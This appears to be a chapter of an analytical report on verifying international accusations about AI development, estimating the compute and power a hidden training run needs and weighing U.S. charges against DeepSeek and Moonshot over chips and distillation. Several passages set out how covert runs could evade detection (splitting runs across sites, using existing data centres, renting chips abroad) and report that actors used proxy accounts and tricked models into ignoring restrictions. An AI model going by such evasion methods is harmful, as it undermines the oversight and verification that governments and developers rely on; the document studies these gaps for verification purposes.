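Private diplomacy skews the sample further. In a hypothetical set of 100 violations, 60 are easy to correct and 40 are hard. If accusers always protest privately first, they settle the 60 out of public view. They then make the other 40 public, and the accused give way in ten. Public accusation appears to work only 25% of the time, although it might have settled the easy cases just as well as the private protests did. The table also doesn't record when an accusation deters a third country from cheating.

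It is harder still to show that an accusation caused what came after it. In almost every row where the accused gave something up, the accuser or its allies also applied another kind of pressure, such as a blockade, an army on the border or the promise of a treaty. The most useful evidence is a record of what the accused said in private. Katayev's note and the 1987 list of offers show Soviet officials conceding the American charge among themselves and working out what they might get in return for the radar. Hoffman published English translations of both in 2010, more than twenty years after Katayev and the six officials wrote them.

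## What outsiders can see of an undisclosed AI training run

American analysts could work out the Krasnoyarsk radar's purpose from its location and the direction it faced. A large AI data centre is just as easy to see from orbit, but it looks the same whether its chips are training a model for an army or answering customers' questions. The evidence outsiders can collect is mostly about buildings, chips and people, and much less often about the computation itself.

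### How big a site the run would need

Suppose a developer wants to do 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days on Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit for counting AI hardware. Each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about a fifth of its theoretical peak.

1. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the chips together must do 6.4 × 10^19 operations a second.
2. At 4 × 10^14 each, that takes about 160,000 chips.
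3. At 1.4 kilowatts (kW) per chip, which includes its share of the servers and network around it, they need about 225 megawatts (MW).

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a similar power figure of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, or 1.3 kW each.

The power needed for a given amount of computing varies a good deal between chips. A Blackwell chip in one of Nvidia's GB200 racks does about two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100 and draws about 1.2 kW by itself. Epoch AI's *Methodology* includes an allowance for servers and networks that raises this to 2.1 kW per Blackwell chip. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks data centres with satellite images, permits and company statements. Its *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that uses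 Chinese chips and has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW, or about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent. An H100-equivalent is the hardware needed to match one H100's peak speed.

| Hardware | Number needed | Power for each | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 160,000 chips | 1.4 kW | 225 MW |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200) | 64,000 chips | 2.1 kW | 135 MW |
| Huawei Ascend | 160,000 H100-equivalents | 2.1 kW | 340 MW |

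The table assumes that all three kinds of chip run at the same share of their peak speed in practice. If Huawei's chips run at a smaller share, the last figure is too low.

All of these totals are well below the power capacity of the biggest sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site at about 1,037 MW in November 2026, followed by Colossus 2 at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. The run on H100s would use just over a fifth of New Carlisle's capacity. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. New Carlisle's capacity might therefore be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW, so the error in the estimate could be larger than the run's total power use.

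A smaller site only needs more time. At its present size, Horinger could do the same computation in about six months.

### Construction, cooling and electricity

Builders put up a data centre in stages, so satellites can photograph it many times during construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. Free low-resolution images show when builders clear the ground and put on the roofs. Sharper commercial images show rows of cooling units with fans on top, backup generators along the walls and an electrical substation. Together these features distinguish a data centre from most other large buildings. A building with only trucks and loading areas visible around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

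Analysts often start with a tip. Epoch's researchers, for example, read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, found a large patch of recently cleared land, and matched the buildings to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. They also rely on building and air-quality permits, which American local governments typically publish online.

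This works less well in countries with fewer public documents. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Only three of the 86 sites in the version behind Globaïa's *The Build-out* are Chinese. Globaïa rightly treats this as a limit of open sources, not a count of what China has built.

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so outsiders can roughly estimate how much power a data centre's chips can use from its outdoor cooling equipment. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document gave nearly the same figure. But at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that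 size. Some large data centres have no obvious outdoor cooling equipment, though Epoch expects this to become less common as chips run hotter.

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide them. This claim relies on one test by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. The hypothetical run needs at least 13 times that much power, so analysts would probably find the building if it housed only that run. But finding a data centre is no reason to suspect it. The paper cites a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceeded 10 MW, and most of those probably did ordinary business computing.

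Electricity records could help identify a data centre, because it draws a high, steady load, unlike most shops and offices. Cryptocurrency mines and refrigerated warehouses can look similar. The accuser would also need the power company's cooperation, which a government under suspicion is unlikely to allow.

Even an accurate estimate of a data centre's power does not show which type of chip it uses. Epoch believes Horinger uses Huawei chips partly because of what the company has disclosed and which chips were available. If the chips were Blackwells, the same 170 MW could run about 200,000 H100-equivalents, two and a half times Epoch's figure. A photograph of a data centre in Inner Mongolia therefore could not have settled the February charge that DeepSeek was using Blackwells there.

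### Chip sales, contracts and rented computers

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so analysts can start from the number produced and try to find out who bought them. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming an owner, and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

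A million H100s would be enough for about six runs of the hypothetical size. That is an upper limit on what somebody could hide, and most of the chips probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has looked up. Sales records become less useful after the first buyer, because a reseller may pass the chips on and the final owner may rent them out. American rules require exporters to trace the end user, but *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, finds gaps in enforcement.

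Contracts sometimes reveal a buyer's purpose. C4ADS lists purchases by Chinese universities, including a facial recognition server for Minzu University. Another university, whose project was about the remote control of a container terminal, has also supplied a ship-design institute that belongs to a state defence manufacturer. The university therefore has a military customer, but it may not have wanted the chips for that customer, since container ports have their own uses for AI.

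The Chinese army's purchasing documents are more direct evidence of military demand, and Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on them. But a tender describes what an army wants to buy, which may differ from what it receives. An army is also least likely to advertise its most secret projects, so the lack of a tender for a large training run would be weak evidence that no such run took place.

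Rented chips, the subject of an American rule in November 2026, are harder to track. Satellite images might show a data centre abroad and a land register might list its owner, but neither would identify the tenant. The company that rents out the chips knows how many the customer used, for how long, and who paid, but it may not know what the customer was computing or whether the customer was acting for somebody else.

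ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses computing power unless providers have to check who their customers are. That seems right for facts that only the provider records. But when the computing power is rented abroad, the host country's government can demand those records under its own law, which no foreign accuser can do with a data centre in China.

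### Staff and insiders

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. A similar silence among AI researchers would be weaker evidence today, because companies already keep much of their research from competitors. Job advertisements and researchers' job changes can suggest that a new project exists, but they rarely show what it is for.

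Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development, a fairly small number to watch. Their experiments are much harder to find than a full training run. Scher cites an analysis which found that about half of the technical advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had taken fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

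An insider can reveal who ordered the run and why, which satellites and sales records cannot. The chance of a disclosure rises quickly with the number of people who know. If each person has a one in a thousand chance per year of telling a foreign government, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disclosure in a year is 26% with 300 people and 86% with 2,000. Scher expects AI systems to take over much of the research, which could reduce the number of people who know.

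Insiders may also be wrong, or may invent things, as Curveball did about Iraq. The technical parts of their accounts are the easiest to test. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* checks a leaked transcript, in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discusses his company's computing and Huawei's systems, against technical papers and supply-chain data. If a source described a run that needed more chips than the site could power, an analyst would have good reason to doubt the rest of the account. A plausible number would be weaker evidence in the account's favor, since anyone who knows the industry could make one up.

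### The released model

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives outsiders something they can examine for as long as they like. They can count the parameters, which are the individual numbers in the model, and use a common rule of thumb for the main stage of training:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training data

A common rule estimates training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, which are the pieces of words that the model reads. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only those. A hypothetical model that uses 500 billion parameters per token needs 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train on 20 trillion tokens and three times as much for 60 trillion. The weights show how many parameters the model uses but not how many tokens it was trained on, so outsiders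 who don't trust the developer's account must guess the amount of data from how well the model performs. The rule omits later stages of training, failed attempts and the compute used for any larger model whose outputs the developer used for distillation.

The weights reveal less about hardware. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot*, it was impossible to verify which chips had trained DeepSeek's model because the company had released no training code. DePue later claimed to have found traces of Blackwell chips in published weights. If other researchers can confirm this, the *Snapshot*'s assessment would be too pessimistic.

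A released model is evidence of a training run that has already finished. An army with a secret model would have little reason to release it, so this evidence is most likely to be missing in the cases that worry accusers most.

### Training a model or serving its users

Outsiders who have found a large site, estimated its power correctly and identified its chips still don't know what the chips are computing. Epoch AI defines AI data centres as places where developers may experiment on, train and deploy models. One site can do all of these at once, for several tenants. The contracts between developers and the companies that rent them computing power are often secret.

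Power use might offer a clue, because a long training run tends to keep its chips busy around the clock, while user demand rises and falls with the time of day. But satellite images of cooling equipment show capacity, not hourly consumption. Many operators also fill quiet hours with other work for commercial reasons. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from use, since some newer training methods have a model generate huge numbers of answers and learn from the best ones.

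Researchers who design verification schemes have mostly accepted that they need people or equipment inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals. Six of them, including those from MIRI, from Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, and from Mauricio Baker and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, use satellites to look for hidden sites, and all six also call for on-site inspectors. The RAND group's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds checks built into the chips, devices that monitor network traffic, sensors that measure the computing done, and whistleblower programmes.

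*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), from Oxford, shows how much access such a check can require. Its method puts a device on every wire that carries information in or out of the data centre. The device computes a hash (a short code that changes if the data change) of everything that passes. An auditor can later demand the original data, confirm that they match the hash, and have a secure facility test whether the operator kept to the rules. Outsiders cannot do this by satellite or without the operator's consent, and an operator who consented would already have accepted something close to inspection.

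Remote monitoring can support an accusation that somebody has built or expanded a large data centre, and sometimes that the centre is running, but on its own it can almost never support an accusation that a particular army is training a model there.

### False alarms among 106 data centres

Since no single trace is enough, an agency might combine several into a screening test and look more closely at the sites that fail. How well this works depends on how many innocent sites there are. Strider (2025), a company that sells intelligence drawn from public data, claimed in a May press release to have identified 207 Chinese-owned AI data centres, of which 106 were operating. The figure of 106 can serve as an example even if the company's count is wrong.

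Suppose that exactly one of the 106 sites is conducting a forbidden training run. The test flags a violator 80% of the time and an innocent site 5% of the time. On average it will flag 0.8 violators and 5.25 of the 105 innocent sites. The probability that any flagged site is the violator is then:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 5.25) = 13%

A flag has a likelihood ratio of 16 and raises the probability that a site is in violation from just under 1% to about one in eight. A government that publicly accused every flagged site would therefore be wrong about seven times in eight. The test would flag about five sites even if there were no violator.

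Catching every violator would raise the chance that a site that fails the test is a violator from 13% to only 16%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 43%. If a second test had the same error rates but used different evidence, the chance would be 71% for a site that failed both. The evidence must differ because two teams who measured the same cooling towers would tend to make the same mistake.

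Strider's evidence shows how hard it is to find a good test. It reports that 88 of the 856 organisations involved in China's data centres have at least one documented tie to the army, the defence industry or an organisation under American sanctions. These ties do not establish that China meant the building programme to serve military aims from the beginning, as Strider suggests. Strider found no such tie for about nine in ten of the organisations, and a large construction or telecommunications company may well sell to both the army and civilian customers. If data centres without a military purpose have these ties nearly as often as those with one, the ties have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

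### How much could stay hidden, and for how long

Deliberate concealment makes every estimate less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the upper end would be difficult to hide. The hypothetical run needs 160,000, which is above that range if all the chips are in one place. Developers can also spread training over several sites, so that no single building shows the run's full size. Koopmanschap and Barten add that intelligence agencies may be able to do more than the public research shows.

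The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a more specific estimate in July 2026 with Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and let inspectors count their chips. According to a passage quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, China could secretly gather between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% confidence interval) before the United States had "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. The estimate assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the agreement, and that the United States competently carries out the plan's policies.

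For the 20.2 million chips that Epoch counted, the range would be roughly 20,000 to 280,000 chips, and the upper part would be enough for the hypothetical run. The world would have far more chips by the time of the scenario's agreement, so the same percentages would mean a much larger hidden stock. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* seems to express the same judgement in more positive terms, estimating that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

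The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Its estimate also assumes audits and customer records from the chipmakers, which no agreement requires today. Without them, more chips could probably escape notice. But "unambiguous" is a high standard, and an agency might have strong suspicions well before it had evidence that good.

The longer a project lasts, the more likely an agency is to discover it. Suppose the agency has a 5% chance of discovering a project each month. It would have a 14% chance of finding a 90-day run before the run ends. If the developer must first build a data centre, and the whole project takes two years, the chance rises to 71%. Using chips in an existing commercial data centre would avoid the warning that construction gives, because outsiders would have seen the building go up years earlier and had no reason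 to object.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how quickly a country would have to discover a rival's secret project to be able to respond. In his example, two countries have agreed to pause, but the one that is six months behind secretly continues. At the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a project that begins two years in needs only 5.7 months. Gan assumed these values or took them from a scenario, and he does not estimate how quickly an agency would detect such a project. On his figures, an agency that took eight months to detect a project begun at the start of the pause would have four months left to respond, but if the project began two years later, the rival would catch up before the agency detected it.

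## The American accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot AI

Between June 2025 and July 2026, American officials accused DeepSeek and a Beijing rival, Moonshot AI, of using forbidden chips and copying American models. They also accused DeepSeek of helping the Chinese army. The accusations concern American export controls and the terms that American AI companies set for their customers, not breaches of a treaty. The officials published very little evidence, so most of what outsiders can check came from journalists, companies and independent researchers.

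### DeepSeek, the army and the H100s

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters, on condition of anonymity, that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. According to Asia Financial, the official said the company appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the army and the defence industry. The official also said DeepSeek had provided technology services to army research institutions and shared user data with Beijing's surveillance apparatus.

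Outsiders could look for the procurement records, but these are weak evidence that DeepSeek helped willingly. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a military supplier can download a model and build a product on it without asking. The official anticipated this objection by saying that the support went "above and beyond" open access, but Reuters' account includes no contract, date or named institution that would let anyone check this claim.

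That October, Reuters published its own analysis of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records. Several army procurement documents named DeepSeek, while only one named Alibaba's Qwen model, according to The Decoder's *Reuters: Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China's military research*. The state arms maker Norinco had also shown a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's AI. But HotNews.ro's *Câini roboți și roiuri de drone cu inteligență artificială* reports that Reuters could not establish whether all the products had been built, and cautioned that a patent need not describe a working technology. The documents show that the army and its suppliers want DeepSeek's models. They would want a strong free model whether or not its developer cooperated, so their demand is almost no evidence that DeepSeek willingly supports them.

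The official's second charge was that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of Nvidia's H100 chips, which Washington had barred from China since 2022. The official said the company had "sought to use shell companies" in South-East Asia to evade the controls, and was trying to gain remote access to American chips in data centres there, but declined to say whether the evasion had succeeded. This left the charge unclear, because if the H100s were in China, somebody had probably broken the export rules, but DeepSeek might have been able to rent the same chips abroad legally.

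Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and that Washington restricted about a year later. Nvidia had an obvious interest in this answer. DeepSeek had given the same account in its December 2024 paper on its V3 model, and that account can at least be tested for consistency:

1. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek said it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
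2. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours for this stage, which is about 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds.
3. Each chip therefore did about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

That is a realistic speed for an H800, which does arithmetic as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. The account is consistent, but DeepSeek supplied most of the numbers, and it covers only one training run. A company could truthfully report an H800 run and use H100s for experiments or for its next model, so Nvidia and the official might both have been right.

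### Blackwells in Inner Mongolia

The Information, an American technology news site, published the first detailed account of Blackwell chips at DeepSeek on 10 December 2025, citing unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises the report. According to the sources, the chips first went into data centres in countries that could legally receive them. After the companies developing the server equipment had inspected the installations, smugglers dismantled them and shipped the chips to China.

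The official who briefed Reuters in February 2026 added a probable location and the authority of the US government, but not necessarily a second source. The official would not explain how the government knew, and the newspaper's informants might have been American officials or people who had talked to American investigators. A reader who treated each story as independent evidence might therefore have counted one informant twice.

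The official also told Reuters that the United States expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators of American chips from the model, according to Arab News. Like the American account of how Russia had disguised its missile tests, this prediction explains why evidence might be missing but provides none. It also makes the accusation hard to refute, because traces of Blackwell chips in the model would confirm the charge, while their absence would seem to confirm the cover-up. DePue claims to have found such traces in DeepSeek's published weights. If other researchers can reproduce the finding, it would strengthen the charge about the chips and suggest that the forecast of a cover-up was wrong, but it could not show where the chips were or who had supplied them.

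The briefing came while the administration was arguing over chip sales to China. In December President Trump had agreed to let Chinese firms buy the H200, Nvidia's second most advanced chip, but shipments had stalled, and officials still had to decide whether DeepSeek could buy any. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that selling advanced chips to China discouraged Huawei and other Chinese competitors from catching up. Opponents of the sales had a motive to publicize smuggling. Saif Khan, a former National Security Council official, told Reuters that reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed why H200 approvals would be a "lifeline" for Chinese companies. This motive is a reason for some suspicion, but it may explain the timing of the briefing better than its content, since an official can also leak a true report because it is useful.

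### Companies that accuse their rivals

The companies that say their models were copied hold much of the evidence for distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns against its Claude models. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Anthropic counted more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges, and attributed more than 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot.

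The totals average about 670 exchanges per account, which an ordinary software company could easily reach. The charge therefore depends less on the volume than on whether Anthropic correctly linked the accounts to one another and to the three developers. Outsiders cannot repeat that work, because only Anthropic has the full records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* reports that American businesses were increasingly choosing cheaper Chinese models. Sanctions on the developers of those models would probably send some customers back to American models.

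The records may still be accurate. A company can lose trust by making a false accusation, and at least one American developer has held back. When reporters asked in July whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell. OpenAI would have benefited from making that accusation, so its restraint makes the accusations it does make more credible.

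The White House made its own accusation that April. Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*. He said they used proxy accounts to avoid detection and tricked models into ignoring their restrictions. He also promised to share government intelligence with AI companies. That month, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI began using an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, to exchange data about copying attempts.

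Such sharing helps the companies block suspicious accounts, but it also makes their accusations less independent. If Anthropic's records reach OpenAI and the White House, all three may make the same accusation based only on Anthropic's judgement about who was behind an account.

### The charge that Kimi K3 copied Fable

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several tests, but not Anthropic's newer flagship, Claude Fable 5. Six days after the release, Kratsios wrote on X: "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic’s Fable". According to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*, he added that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched quickly between methods of access to avoid detection.

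Kratsios gave more detail than in his April memo, naming the model and describing the method, but he published no accounts, dates or records of exchanges. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers who objected to the charge pointed to this lack of evidence, and that some credited K3's own technical innovations.

Some public evidence came from K3's own responses. Soon after the release, users circulated a screenshot in which the model introduced itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, then analysed many of its responses and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. Anyone with access to K3 can repeat this test, so it is better evidence than an official's assurance.

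The slips are still modest evidence for what Kratsios said. Training on Claude's answers would make them more likely, but the internet also contains many conversations with Claude, and a developer that collected web pages carelessly could pick those up. If the slips would occur 80% of the time with distillation and 40% without it (both figures are hypothetical), observing them doubles the odds of distillation. They don't show whether any distilled answers came from Fable or from earlier Claude models, which Anthropic said Moonshot had been querying before February.

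The day after Kratsios's post, British and American government evaluators reported that K3's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of other frontier models. This is evidence against the idea that Moonshot had copied everything Fable could do. It is little evidence against the narrower charge that Moonshot had copied only some of Fable's capabilities, because a developer that wanted a good programming assistant might never have asked Fable about hacking, or Fable might have refused to answer.

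### Whether there was enough time

*White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some industry experts doubted Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models were released so close together. Anthropic launched Fable on 9 June, only 37 days before K3's release. Access to Fable stopped later that month and resumed around 1 July. That left Moonshot about 15 days before K3's release, plus whatever it had collected before the interruption.

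This period was far too short for Fable to supply the main training data. Suppose Moonshot collected 3.4 million exchanges, the number Anthropic had counted earlier, and each was 2,000 tokens long. That would be 6.8 billion tokens, while the main stage of training for a large model might use 30 trillion, over four thousand times as many.

But a developer can distil another model late in its own model's training. Collecting 3.4 million exchanges in 15 days averages fewer than three a second, spread over thousands of accounts. If K3 uses 100 billion parameters for each token, training on those exchanges takes about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which a thousand H100s could do in about three hours. Testing the result and preparing it for release would take longer, so Moonshot would have had to hurry, but the schedule is possible.

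The timing objection is a good argument against the claim that K3 is essentially a copy of Fable. But Kratsios said only that Moonshot had distilled Fable "for the development of" K3, which would be true even if Fable had contributed a small amount at the end. Moonshot could also have distilled earlier Claude models for months, in which case the accusation of distillation would be correct except for the model it named.

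### Chips in Thailand

In his post, Kratsios also accused Moonshot of having "acquired" servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips, which belong to the Blackwell line, and of having "accessed" GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models. *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (Stan, 2026) reports the charge as a breach of both American export rules and the AI companies' terms of service. The terms of service apply to distillation. Whether Moonshot's use of the chips was illegal depends on how it got access to them.

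The United States already restricted exports of such chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the servers were going. If Moonshot bought the servers, somebody probably needed a licence. If it rented time on servers that a Thai company owned, the law was less settled, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, had previously advised that they did not cover providing computing capacity in itself. In May 2025 it had warned that a licence might be needed if the provider knew a Chinese customer was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, which Kratsios did not allege.

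Kratsios's two verbs therefore describe different acts. "Acquired" suggests a breach of the controls, but he gave no place, date or seller. He placed what Moonshot "accessed" in Thailand, where the access might have been legal, and wrote only that training was its likely purpose. He did not quite claim that an illegal training run took place in Thailand, though a reader could easily conclude that the government had established this.

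### Replies from Moonshot and Beijing

Moonshot had not responded publicly by 23 July. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI* reports that the company later denied using distillation to build K3 and said the model came from its own innovations. Like most denials, this is weak evidence either way.

China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 27 July in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), saying that the American charges had neither evidence nor a legal basis. It raised its own version of the timing objection, citing the very short intervals between the releases of American and Chinese models. It added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research and training.

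The ministry named none of those companies and gave less detail than Kratsios had. Its counter-charge may well be true, but it describes a different offence. Several Chinese developers publish their weights under licences that allow others to train on the outputs, whereas Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. The ministry's point about double standards was stronger, since distillation is common in the industry. Kratsios had tried to answer this by distinguishing "legitimate" distillation from the "large-scale, covert" kind. That distinction could become the basis of a rule, but he did not say how many exchanges count as large-scale or whether breaking a company's terms is enough to make distillation theft.

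The ministry's statement didn't mention the servers or Thailand.

### A rental contract from August

More specific evidence about Moonshot's chips appeared on 10 November, when Bloomberg reported that it had seen financing documents for a deal signed in August. Under the deal, Moonshot would rent 32 servers in Qingyang, in western China, containing Nvidia's B300 chips, another Blackwell product. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI rented Nvidia’s top chips in China, Bloomberg reports* (2026), the rent was 432 million yuan, or about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg put at roughly 350% more than the going American rate.

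The owner, Lingmeixin, describes itself as a distributor of DJI drones. It had bought the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks, and the documents do not show how that company got them. Nvidia and Super Micro, which made the servers, said they did no business with the firms involved. Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained an export licence.

Moonshot disputed the documents and said it had no business relationship with Lingmeixin and had not taken part in the financing. This could be true, because Lingmeixin had a reason to exaggerate its connection with a famous customer. It had used the servers and the Moonshot contract as security for a 200 million yuan loan from a Beijing bank. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the records no longer mentioned Moonshot. Someone may have corrected a false entry or removed an accurate but embarrassing one.

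Even if the contract is genuine, it does not prove the July charge. It dates from August, after K3's release, and concerns servers in China, not Thailand. It makes the charge somewhat more believable, because a company that rented banned chips in August might also have done so in the spring. The deal was also small. Servers of this type normally hold eight chips, which would make 256 in total. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, they would complete about 2 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, or 0.4% of the hypothetical 5 × 10^26 FLOP run. They would be useful for experiments or for serving customers, but training another K3 on them would take too long to be practical.

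### American models in military research

None of the charges against Moonshot concerned weapons. The best public evidence that distillation helps the Chinese armed forces comes from a Reuters review of more than 80 academic papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen further cases in the literature.

In one case, researchers in PLA Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, wanted help with sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for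 a system that monitors social media.

These cases are well documented because the researchers published them. They are also small, and they involved models that were far behind the leading ones by 2026. Other cases in the review may involve no American model. The National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that it would fit on a drone, and the Academy of Military Sciences did something similar with a model that recognises targets. An army can distil its own models in this way, so the 80 documents are not a count of American models copied for military use.

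The review supports the general claim that Chinese military researchers know how to distil models and have used American ones, but it does not show that DeepSeek or Moonshot did so on the army's behalf. To connect K3 to the army, an official would need evidence of a contract, a customer or a military version of the model.

### How much evidence each charge has

| Charge | Published with it | Added later | Judgement |
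|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek willingly helps the army | A count of procurement records | Papers and tenders showing the army's interest | Possible, but the records are a poor test of it |
| DeepSeek has many H100s | A chip and a region | No direct evidence | Plausible; Nvidia's denial covers only known use |
| DeepSeek trained on Blackwells | A chip and a region | DePue's analysis of weights | Plausible, and outsiders can test part of it |
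| Moonshot distilled Fable | A model and a method | No records of exchanges | Distillation of some Claude model is likelier than not; Fable is unproven |
| Moonshot used GB300s in Thailand | A chip and a country | Disputed papers about other servers | Plausible, but perhaps legal |

Most of these charges reach the second level on the earlier scale for published evidence, where outsiders know which system or place to look at. Kratsios's description of the access platform reaches the third. No official released any raw data, and the material that others can test, K3's answers and the published weights, came from the accused companies.

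### The November chip rule

Hamit reports that the day before Kratsios posted his accusation in July, Treasury Secretary Bessent warned that foreign companies that stole American intellectual property could face sanctions or a place on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. A BIS spokesperson confirmed a formal investigation into whether Chinese firms such as Moonshot were obtaining advanced American chips. An official told The Information that discussions about listing Moonshot were only preliminary (*U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*).

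Moonshot continued to look for chips abroad. In early November it was reportedly seeking to rent Nvidia chips in Europe, which American law did not then restrict (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

On 15 November BIS announced a rule meant to close this gap, and the rule took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. Its announcement named no Chinese firm. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips for any data centre in the world that will give a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. It also covers chips already installed and adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, as National Law Review's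 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

The threshold corresponds to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed above, that many chips could repeat the main stage of DeepSeek V3's training in about four months, but the hypothetical run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take them more than fifty years. A customer could not easily avoid the threshold by splitting a run between sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share a workload.

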